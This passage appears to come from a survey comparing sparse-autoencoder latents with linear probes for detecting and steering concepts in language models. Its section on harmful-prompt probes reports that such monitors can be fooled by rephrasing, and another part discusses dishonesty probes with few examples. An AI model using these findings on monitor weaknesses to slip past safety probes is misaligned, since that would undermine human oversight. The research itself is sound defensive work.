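The "living room" task was among the eight with shifted test data. One latent separated the original English texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

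Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether removing irrelevant latents from the sparse probe would help. One language model described the top eight latents, and another, o1, ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the translated texts by 0.024, a small fraction of the earlier drop. The same method raised the AUC by 0.052 on another task and failed on a third. The ranking was also unreliable. On the French texts, the best of the eight latents was the one o1 had ranked last, whose description mentioned laboratory equipment.

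In an earlier account of the project, its two lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, report that ordinary probes did much better than sparse ones on translated texts. They attribute this to the SAEs being trained mostly on English text. A latent for "control group" likewise scored perfectly in English but did not fire on Spanish, German or French translations.

The probe and the latent agreed almost completely on the English texts, but they were responding to different things. The latent detected an English phrase, while the probe responded to something that partly carried over to other languages. Testing on more English sentences would not have revealed this difference.

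### How the first conclusion reversed

That earlier account was a forum post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" Kantamneni and Engels wrote it after a two-week research sprint, using just over 60 datasets. Sparse probes beat the ordinary methods in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. Their advantage seemed to grow with label noise. They won on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of labels were flipped, and on over 60% at higher noise levels. The post recommended sparse probes as a useful addition to practitioners' tools. Kantamneni and Engels later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative".

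Part of the change lies in what they counted. The post reported how often sparse probes won, while the paper reported how much a practitioner would gain on average. With few examples, sparse probes had their largest wins but also their largest losses, so frequent wins were compatible with no average gain. The post also used an SAE that had done best on the test data, an advantage no practitioner would have. (It chose the ordinary methods by their test scores too, which worked in the other direction.)

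Stronger baselines removed other advantages of sparse probes. Researchers at Anthropic had found that sparse probes did slightly better than ordinary ones on one dataset when using every token in the text rather than just the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this approach on a random sample of their datasets by taking each latent's highest activation in the text. The share of datasets on which sparse probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

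But the ordinary probe still saw only the last token. Giving it the highest value of each raw entry, as the Anthropic researchers had done, works badly because single entries usually have no meaning of their own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained an attention probe, which computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

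where $x_t$ is the activation of token $t$. The vector $q$ learns which tokens matter, and $v$ learns what to look for in them. With this probe among the baselines, the sparse probes' share fell to 8.7%. Most of their apparent advantage had come from seeing more tokens, which has nothing to do with having a dictionary of concepts.

### Is detection a fair test?

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected to using the same layer for every task. Kantamneni and colleagues had chosen layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because the ordinary methods did best there. The reader argued that a model might represent some concept with a few latents at layer 10 and only indirectly at layer 20. An ordinary probe at layer 20 could then combine many weak cues, but a sparse probe would be limited to a few latents. The reader suggested adding every method at several layers to the quiver. Someone replied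 that the single layer probably does favour ordinary probes somewhat, but predicted that the difference would be small.

A more basic objection was that even a perfect SAE might do worse than an ordinary probe. If an SAE made no reconstruction errors and each of its latents stood for one of the model's own concepts, "ran on the front page" would probably not be among those concepts. A sparse probe would have to approximate it from related latents, while an ordinary probe could fit it directly. On this view, a low score comes from the label not matching any of the model's concepts rather than from a flaw in the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the true concepts might give only a mild advantage. This explanation is hard to test on a real model because nobody has a list of the model's concepts.

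Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs should be used to discover unknown concepts rather than to detect known ones. When a researcher already knows the concept and has labels for it, there are many other ways to find it. An SAE is more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. For example, to learn what makes people click on headlines, a researcher can train an SAE on representations of the headlines, select latents that predict clicks, and have a language model name them. The names might be "asks a question" or "mentions a protest".

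Unreliable latents are acceptable for this use because the researcher can check the result without them. Once the concept has a name, people or a language model can label the headlines directly, and the researcher can test whether the concept predicts clicks. A latent that misses half the protest headlines may still have led the researcher to the right idea, whereas in detection every miss lowers the score.

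In sparse probing, researchers use the same labels to train the ordinary probe and to choose the latents. If they instead find a concept through the SAE before anyone has labelled it, the labels cannot have influenced the choice of latent. A probe trained on those labels afterwards is a somewhat more independent check, as long as the labellers do not simply label the texts on which the latent fired.

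A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and Peng and colleagues say this explains the poor detection results. But a probe on latents need not do worse than one on activations, because a linear probe cannot use all the information in an activation. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, and a nonlinear step can separate overlapping concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Linear recovery would need roughly 20,000 dimensions, while a good nonlinear method would need only about 920. A typical language model has about 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for linear recovery.

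They also have some evidence that a better dictionary can beat probes trained on raw activations. They learned a dictionary with a classical algorithm and worked out the active latents separately for each activation, using repeated small corrections instead of a single pass through an encoder. On the small model Pythia-70M, this was the only unsupervised method they tried that beat the probes. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. The SAEs' shortfall therefore comes at least partly from how researchers currently train them.

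### What SAEBench measures

How good a sparse probe looks can depend on what researchers compare it with. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. One measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. Another measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict which texts activate it. Four test whether changing a few latents affects one concept without disturbing others. The other two, sparse probing and feature absorption, measure how well latents match labelled concepts.

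The sparse-probing metric uses 35 tasks from five datasets, including language identification on the European Parliament texts. It averages each latent over all tokens in a text and gives the probe only one, two or five latents. Every SAE scored well above a probe that used the same number of entries from the raw activation. On Gemma 2 2B, that raw-activation probe scored 0.65. Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probe use all the entries, so their results do not conflict with these. A probe on a few latents predicts a concept much better than one on a few raw entries, but usually no better than one on the whole activation.

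Differences between the SAEs were small and noisy, so the metric is better for showing that latents carry concept information than for choosing between two SAEs.

In feature absorption, a latent misses part of its concept because a more specific latent covers that part. Suppose an SAE has one latent for tokens that start with S and another for the token "snake". Both should fire on "snake". But "snake" always starts with S, so the SAE can activate one fewer latent if the "snake" latent also adds the "starts with S" direction. The first latent then fires on tokens that start with S, except "snake".

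To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues train an ordinary probe for each first letter and treat its direction, $p$, as the truth. Latent $i$ contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ along this direction, where $a_i$ is its activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. If $M$ is the total contribution of the main latents for the letter and $A$ that of the latents which stand in for them, the absorption score on a token is

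$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

If the "starts with S" latent contributes 0.2 on "snake" and the "snake" latent contributes 0.8, the score is 0.8. The metric in effect measures disagreement between an SAE and a probe, with the probe taken as correct.

Absorption barely lowers sparse probing scores. A latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S and on nothing else still has an AUC of 0.975, because the missed 5% only tie with the negative examples. Yet the missed words may follow no pattern a person would guess. Absorption got worse with larger dictionaries for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow latents together.

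A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to another. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) introduces an SAE that applies a learned linear map to the activation, then uses a single direction per latent for both detection and reconstruction. It outperformed existing SAEs and the raw activations on SAEBench, but its gains were marginal on the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

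### A handful of positive examples

People who want to monitor a model for dishonesty may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour but only a few of dishonest behaviour. Sparse probes seem well suited to this imbalance. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied the problem in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using spam detection on Gemma 2 9B and honesty detection on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained sparse probes with $k = 1{,}024$ as well as linear, attention and centroid-based probes.

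With one to ten positive examples, using all the available negatives rather than an equally small number raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, it made almost no difference. An ordinary probe can therefore make up for some of the missing positives with negatives, which are easy to collect, and this leaves less for an SAE to contribute.

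Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam emails based on the few real ones. Sparse probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many examples. Linear probes improved moderately, but the gain tapered off when the most emails were added. Probes that compare an activation with the average of each class got much worse. This fits the idea that a fixed dictionary limits how much a classifier can learn from the quirks of repetitive text, although the pattern was less clear on a separate set of text messages.

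No public SAEs existed for the Qwen models in the same study, so Tyagi and Heimersheim used transcoders but kept the name "SAE probe". Anyone using such results as evidence about SAEs should check which dictionary produced them.

### Helices and strands in a protein model

Labels are often debatable in language datasets but less so in proteins, where a program called DSSP can assign every residue (one amino acid in the chain) to a helix, a strand or a coil from the protein's three-dimensional structure. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels to study Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. The model's trunk processes the sequence, and its diffusion module then generates the atoms' positions.

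They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents, 256 of them active at a time, and measured F1, for which a perfect detector scores 1. The results at the end of the trunk were:

| Concept | Probe on raw activations | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Strand | 0.82 | 0.51 |

In the trunk, a probe trained on all the latents together recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1, so the SAE had kept nearly all the information about strands but had no single latent for them. In the diffusion module, the probe recovered about 82%, so the SAE had lost more of this information there.

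The gap for single latents is probably larger than it looks. Jedryszek and colleagues chose and scored the best latent on the same labels, but tested the ordinary probe on new proteins. For rare concepts, the best latent sometimes beat the probe by luck alone. To check for this, they shifted the labels along each protein, so that the labels no longer matched the right residues, and repeated the search. The best latent for the rare concepts scored nearly as well with the shifted labels.

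Single latents were not much better than single neurons either. On average, the best latent scored about 0.03 higher than the best neuron in the trunk and about 0.01 lower in the diffusion module. The difference was large for some concepts, however. For amino acid identity, the best latent scored about 0.86 and the best neuron about 0.36.

Missing labels can affect scores more than any of this. SwissProt, a curated protein database, records helices only where someone has studied them experimentally. The same kind of helix probe scored 0.85 against DSSP labels but only 0.41 against SwissProt labels. DSSP labelled 90% of the apparent false positives as helix residues.

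Jedryszek and colleagues also added the probes' directions to the trunk's activations to see how the predicted structures changed. Compared with random directions of the same size, the helix direction raised the share of residues in helices by 0.039, and the coil direction raised the share in coils by 0.061. The strand direction detected strands in the same proteins with an F1 of 0.78, but adding it turned some helix into coil and left the share of residues in strands unchanged. This may be because strands form between pairs of residues, and Boltz-1 keeps information about pairs in a separate representation that the edit could not reach. The best coil latent detected coils well but, unlike the coil probe, did not produce them, so the two had different effects even though they agreed on which residues are coils.

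### What high and low scores mean

When a single latent scores high on new examples, an SAE trained without labels has learned a feature that separates the labelled classes, but that feature may not be the labelled concept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on a dataset of texts labelled as written by ChatGPT or by a person. One latent reached an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's texts in a space. The researchers then ran the ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it too responded most to punctuation, so the probe and the latent agreed even though both had learned punctuation instead of authorship.

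Another latent had an AUC of at least 0.988 on four tasks. Three concerned topics in the same collection of news articles, and the fourth was to identify short texts. Kantamneni and colleagues think the latent was responding to text length. Any one of the three news scores would have looked like an excellent match on its own. But the latent is not specific to any of the three topics, because it matches them all equally well and so fails Campbell and Fiske's rule that a measure should agree better with its own trait than with others.

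A high score with many latents is even weaker evidence that the methods have found the same unit. It shows that the dictionary preserves the information a classifier needs. In the protein model, for example, all the latents together did almost as well as the raw activations, but no single latent matched strands.

For a low score, it helps to compare three classifiers trained on the same examples.

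| Raw probe | All latents | Best single latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | one latent separates the labelled classes |
| high | high | low | several latents share the concept |
| high | low | low | the SAE has lost the information |
| low | low | low | the layer lacks a linear code for the concept, or the labels are bad |

Only the third pattern is strong evidence against the SAE as a record of what the layer contains. The second is evidence that the concept is not one of the SAE's units, but the probe could still be right about the layer.

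Bad labels are easy to overlook because they lower every score. CoLA is a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but had an AUC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were sentences like "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. (Native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so the models' judgements are not beyond doubt.)

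The ordinary probe also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences. But on the sentences where the models rejected CoLA's label, the single latent was more accurate than a sparse probe with 128 latents, which was more accurate than the ordinary probe. A latent that matched CoLA perfectly would have got all of these sentences wrong. The two probes had presumably learned some of the labelling mistakes, while the latent's SAE was trained without the labels.

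## Detection and steering tasks, and what a gap between probe and SAE means

A latent that ignores labelling mistakes might have an advantage on unfamiliar data, where what a probe learned from those mistakes no longer helps. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on the practical task of detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. They expected a sparse probe to learn fewer spurious correlations from the training set than a dense one, and judged SAEs by whether they were useful in ways that simpler methods are not.

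### Harmful intent in user prompts

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public safety test set, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model complied. The team used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 OOD examples, which came from other datasets and disguised requests in unfamiliar ways. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

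A dense probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training distribution and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Sparse probes on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they transferred less well than the dense probe, usually by a small margin. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the sparse probes would transfer better.

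One possible cause of the gap was the SAE's training text. The public SAEs for this model were trained on ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, but on none of the model's own replies. Finetuning them on real chats closed about half the gap. Retraining from scratch on chats did no better, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the training data.

The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations. This lowered its score by the following amounts:

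| SAE | Training examples | New examples, same distribution | OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts the loss is negligible, so a researcher without OOD data would have concluded that the reconstructions keep everything relevant.

The SAE was more useful for finding faults in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents seemed to detect question marks. It turned out that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other differences in formatting before the final comparison. The dense probe would presumably have used the same cues, so it owes part of its OOD score to the SAE. (As Kantamneni and colleagues showed, people can also find such cues without an SAE.)

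Probes for harmful prompts do not always transfer this well. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. But one probe on Gemma 3 27B, trained on a different set of harmful questions, recognised none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with innocent content while keeping the phrasing, and the probes still classified 63–92% of these prompts as harmful. Accuracy mostly recovered when GPT-4o rephrased the innocent prompts, so the probes had learned the phrasing.

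These results conflict with the 0.999 AUC less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues did not train on disguised prompts or first remove formatting cues from the datasets. They also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so if unfamiliar data lower every score, accuracy there can fall to zero. AUC would stay high as long as harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones.

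### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detecting concepts and on steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a concept. It tested two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatically written labels for SAE latents, and this choice ought to favour the SAEs.

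GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain each concept. Each method could train on 144 examples per concept and then classified about 72 others, including hard negatives that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, the researchers added a method's direction to the activations while the model followed an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a zero on any one makes the final score zero.

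| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for detection and steering together. LoRA finetunes the model by adding small trained matrices to its weights.

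In detection, the latent chosen by its label scores 0.245 below the probe. Choosing the latent with the training examples removes nine-tenths of this gap. So in most cases the dictionary contained a latent that separated the texts, but choosing by label selected the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

Even the good scores are only modest evidence that a probe or latent detects a concept. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, almost the same as the best latents, so GPT-4o-mini's word choice was enough to predict most of the answers. A probe and a latent could agree on these texts because both respond to vocabulary.

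The SAE steers better than the probe, although the probe is better at detection. In steering, the labelled latent scored 0.165 and the probe's direction 0.098. The difference in means detects concepts no better than the probe does, but it steers more than twice as well. This fits the distinction that Haufe and colleagues drew between filters and patterns, since the difference in means is closer to a pattern. Selecting latents for how well they detect concepts did not improve steering. Whether the SAE's direction or the probe's looks wrong therefore depends on whether the standard is detection or steering.

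### Choosing latents for steering

A latent that detects a word well can still be useless for making the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent in Gemma 2 that activates on "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary".

They scored latents for each role. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most when multiplied directly by the model's output matrix. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent after a neutral phrase ("In my experience,") raises the probability of the best-ranked token on the list. Latents in early layers tend to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, but few latents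 score high on both.

On AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave these results:

| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But at layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement was present before they applied the filter. They suggest this may be because they drew different instructions or because the language model's judgements are unstable. The filtered average also covers only the latents that passed, whereas the averages for AxBench's other methods cover every concept.

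Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the automatic labels. They matched latents with the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though still worse than prompting. They had also required a minimum output score, but dropping this requirement made little difference, so latents chosen only because they detect a topic were also good at producing it. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where better detection did not help, and with Arad and colleagues, who found that activations predict little about steering. The choice of concepts may explain the difference. Keeping only the 50 best matches selects concepts for which the SAE has a clean latent, and simple tags are easier to steer towards than many of AxBench's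 labels.

Steering with many latents at once can also beat steering with a probe's direction. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered two models towards a chosen sentiment and away from toxic language. On Llama 2 7B, success in the sentiment task rose from 38% without steering to 48% with a probe's direction and 60% with latents chosen by their difference in mean activation. On Gemma 2 2B, success in the toxicity task was 63% both without steering and with the probe's direction, and 74% with the latents.

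Even these 2026 experiments use models from 2023 and 2024 that have public SAEs, so they don't show how the methods compare on much stronger current models.

### Five explanations for the gap

In detection, a dense probe usually beats one latent or a few. There are at least five possible reasons, most of which Smith and colleagues considered for harmful intent:

1. The concept is not a unit for the model. "Harmful intent" may be a category that people draw around violence, fraud and many other things that the model represents separately.
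2. The model has a direction for the concept, but the SAE missed it.
3. The SAE has the concept, but spread over many latents.
4. The probe combines cues that usually accompany the concept.
5. The SAE represents spurious cues as well as it represents the concept, so a sparse probe may select the wrong latents.

Four tests would distinguish them. The first is to run the dense probe on new texts that lack the usual cues. The second is to train a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions and test it on out-of-distribution data. The third is to remove the latents for known spurious cues from the dictionary and refit a small sparse probe. The fourth is to remove the latents that matter most to a larger sparse probe, one at a time, and compare the effects on the model's output.

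| Explanation | Dense probe without the cues | Probe on reconstructions | Small sparse probe after removing cue latents | Effects of the main latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not a unit | good | good | poor | different |
| 2. Missed by the SAE | good | poor | poor | – |
| 3. Spread over latents | good | good | poor | similar |
| 4. Probe combines cues | poor | – | – | – |
| 5. Spurious cues in the SAE | good | good | good | – |

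The first test singles out the fourth explanation if the dense probe fails. The second test singles out a concept that the SAE missed, and the third singles out spurious cues in the dictionary. Only the fourth test distinguishes a concept that is not a single unit from one that the SAE has split up. Several explanations can hold at once, as Smith and colleagues suspect for harmful intent.

Their results include the second test, in which probes on reconstructions lost 0.04 to 0.05 OOD, so the SAE did discard something relevant. The geometry of the activations did not make this loss unavoidable. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else exactly when the smallest convex region around the concept's activations does not touch the smallest convex region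 around the others. A linear probe can separate them under the same condition, so whenever a probe separates a concept perfectly, a latent that does the same is possible, though training may not produce one.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that the dictionary was the problem in artificial data. When they inferred the active concepts with the true dictionary, a classifier trained on the result was about 97% accurate on unfamiliar combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. With up to 500 concepts, a dictionary learned by a classical method reached 92%, and a linear probe reached 83%. The gap also appears in SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial activations with known concepts, so badly defined human concepts cannot be its only cause.

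They could still be the cause in particular cases. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a model of neutrino detector data predicted how far off an estimate of a neutrino's direction would be, with an AUC of 0.925. No single latent passed the researchers' checks for this property. An estimate can be wrong for many reasons, so the model might well have no unit for the size of the error. But the result would be the same if several latents each covered one kind of error, and only the fourth test could distinguish between these two explanations.

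There is some evidence from steering that SAEs split concepts across latents. Liu and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction with a probe's direction. The latents ranked highest by a statistical score were the most similar to the probe, but a few low-ranked ones were also very similar. When they kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100. Adding latents with directions close to those of the top ones improved steering success by between almost nothing and 4.5 percentage points.

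### Cues that fool the probe, the SAE or both

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked inside a probe by breaking its score into contributions from latents. If $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $w$ the probe's direction, then, apart from a constant and the reconstruction error,

$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

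The probe detects whether a factual statement is true. Gemma 2 9B was told to answer incorrectly when judging such statements "True" or "False". The researchers ranked latents by the size of $w \cdot d_i$ and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 latents in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

Removing 16 shared latents flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. Part of this difference comes from the selection method, because the researchers chose the shared latents partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, removing the shared latents flipped 12% of answers and removing the probe-only latents flipped 8.5%.

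The ranking also leaves out the activation $f_i$. A latent can align well with the probe but rarely fire, and when it doesn't fire, it contributes nothing to the probe's score or the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues took activations into account, the latents that mattered most to the probe flipped 17.6% of answers instead of 6.1%. The probe therefore overlapped more with what the model uses than its direction alone suggested.

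A dataset can make it impossible to tell whether a probe detects a concept or only the cues that accompany it. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation) in Qwen3-14B. The probes were 100% accurate. After the researchers removed everything predictable from the source of the text, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. But each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so removing all information about the source also removed all information about the type, and accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the model represents. The result does show that the original 100% accuracy was not evidence that the model represents reasoning types. To find such a representation, researchers would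 need several types of reasoning in the same format.

SAE latents have the same weakness. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they activated between 45% and 90% of these latents by inserting a few of the tokens most associated with each one into text that contained no reasoning. For the remaining latents, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not, and no latent passed all the tests.

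Sparsity helps to explain this. Suppose that reasoning adds 1 along a direction for the word "wait", plus variation of the same total size spread evenly over $m$ other directions, because people can phrase the same argument in many ways. Assume also that the dictionary contains every one of these directions, all at right angles. An L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ then reduces the strength of each latent by $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero. Ma and colleagues show that the share of the variation's squared strength that survives is at most

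$$\frac{2\,\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the "wait" latent keeps a strength of 0.8. If the variation is spread over 100 directions, each has a typical strength of only 0.1, and at most 5.4% of the total survives. With 400 directions, it is less than 0.01%. The SAE represents the cue well and almost nothing else about the reasoning.

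A linear probe would do no better in this example. The variation averages out to zero, so only the direction for "wait" separates reasoning from other text. The probe and the latent would match closely, but both would detect "wait" rather than reasoning.

### Why a gap is not a contradiction

For harmful intent, a linear probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones along some direction, but no single latent in one particular SAE dictionary separates them as well. Both results can be true, so the gap does not refute either method. It also does not show which method is closer to the model's own concepts, because that depends on which of the five explanations holds.

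The gap shows that probes and SAEs can disagree. If an SAE had a matching latent for everything a probe can detect, finding one would be no evidence that the probe is right. A match supports the probe only if the SAE has one more often when the probe is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the SAE has a matching latent for half of the concepts that the probe correctly identifies. If it also has one for half of the cases in which the probe is wrong, a match doesn't change the researcher's belief. If it has one for only a tenth of those cases, a match multiplies the odds that the probe is right by five.

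The DeepMind study and AxBench mostly bear on the first of these rates, because they measure how well latents do where probes succeed. Measuring the second rate requires cases where the probe is known to be wrong, and these are rarer. In the cases reported so far, the latent often shares the probe's error. The question-mark latent would have supported a probe that had learned the same cue, just as Kantamneni and colleagues' punctuation latent agreed with their probe for ChatGPT's writing. Both methods easily pick up simple cues in the text. A probe that adds up dozens of weak cues is less likely to have a matching latent, so a match is better evidence against that kind of error. The question-mark latent was useful because the researchers looked at what activated it, and it would have misled them if they had only counted it as a second positive result.

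## Comparing transcoders with SAEs

A transcoder is much more like an SAE than a probe is, because it differs from an SAE only in its training target. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct the same activations it takes in.

Suppose the input to an MLP has two independent entries. The first has a variance of 100 but doesn't affect the MLP's output. The second has a variance of 1, and the MLP multiplies it by 10. If a dictionary has room for only one direction, an SAE trained on these inputs will represent the first entry, because leaving it out would add 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the second would add 1. A transcoder will represent the second entry, which accounts for all of the output's variance. The two dictionaries would have nothing in common, though neither would be wrong. A direction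 that both an SAE and a transcoder find probably varies a lot and affects the MLP's output.

### Which directions share a space

A transcoder latent's encoder direction is in the MLP's input space and its decoder direction is in the MLP's output space, whereas both directions of an SAE latent are in the space of the activations the SAE was trained on.

| | SAE on MLP inputs | SAE on MLP outputs |
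|---|---|---|
| Transcoder's encoder direction | same space | different space |
| Transcoder's decoder direction | different space | same space |

An MLP can read a concept along one direction and write it along another, so a cosine between vectors from different spaces doesn't test whether two latents represent the same thing. One can still calculate a cosine for any pair, because all these vectors have the same number of dimensions.

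No single SAE covers both the input and output spaces of a transcoder. For example, if an MLP reads "capital of France" and writes "Paris", an SAE on its inputs might have a latent for the question, an SAE on its outputs might have one for the answer, and a transcoder might have one that connects them. The transcoder latent's encoder direction would match the input SAE's latent, and its decoder direction would match the output SAE's latent.

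SAEs on the residual stream are harder to compare with transcoders. The MLP's output is only one of many contributions to that stream, so a French latent there may respond to something an earlier layer added. Many models also rescale each entry of the stream separately before it enters the MLP, which changes the angles between directions. Researchers can avoid these problems by calculating the activation similarity $\rho$, which is always possible because every latent has an activation on every token, whatever space its directions are in.

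### Comparisons of scores

Researchers first compared transcoders and SAEs to find out which is better. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They had trained the SAE on MLP inputs so that its encoder directions shared a space with the transcoder's. They shuffled the latents and, without knowing which dictionary each came from, looked for a pattern in the texts that activated it most. They judged 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 38 of the SAE's.

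A difference of three could easily be luck, but the kinds of pattern differed more. Of the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 from the transcoder. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Token identity may take up much of the MLP's input but matter less for what the MLP computes.

Paulo and colleagues automated the test and used SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent from 40 examples. In the "fuzzing" test, where guessing would score 50%, the same model then received texts with some tokens highlighted and used the description to predict whether the latent activated on those tokens.

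| Model | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 active latents | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 active latents | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | – | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | – | 85.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | – | 84.6% |

Most of this gain seems to come from the change of target, since adding the linear term to a plain transcoder raised the score by only one to three points. The linear term mattered more for accuracy. In Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, replacing the MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction error by 1.10%, compared with 1.23% for the plain transcoder and 0.73% for the skip transcoder.

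Transcoders and SAEs did about equally well on sparse probing, which surprised Paulo and colleagues because a transcoder isn't trained to keep information that the MLP doesn't use. Feature absorption was also similar, though noisy.

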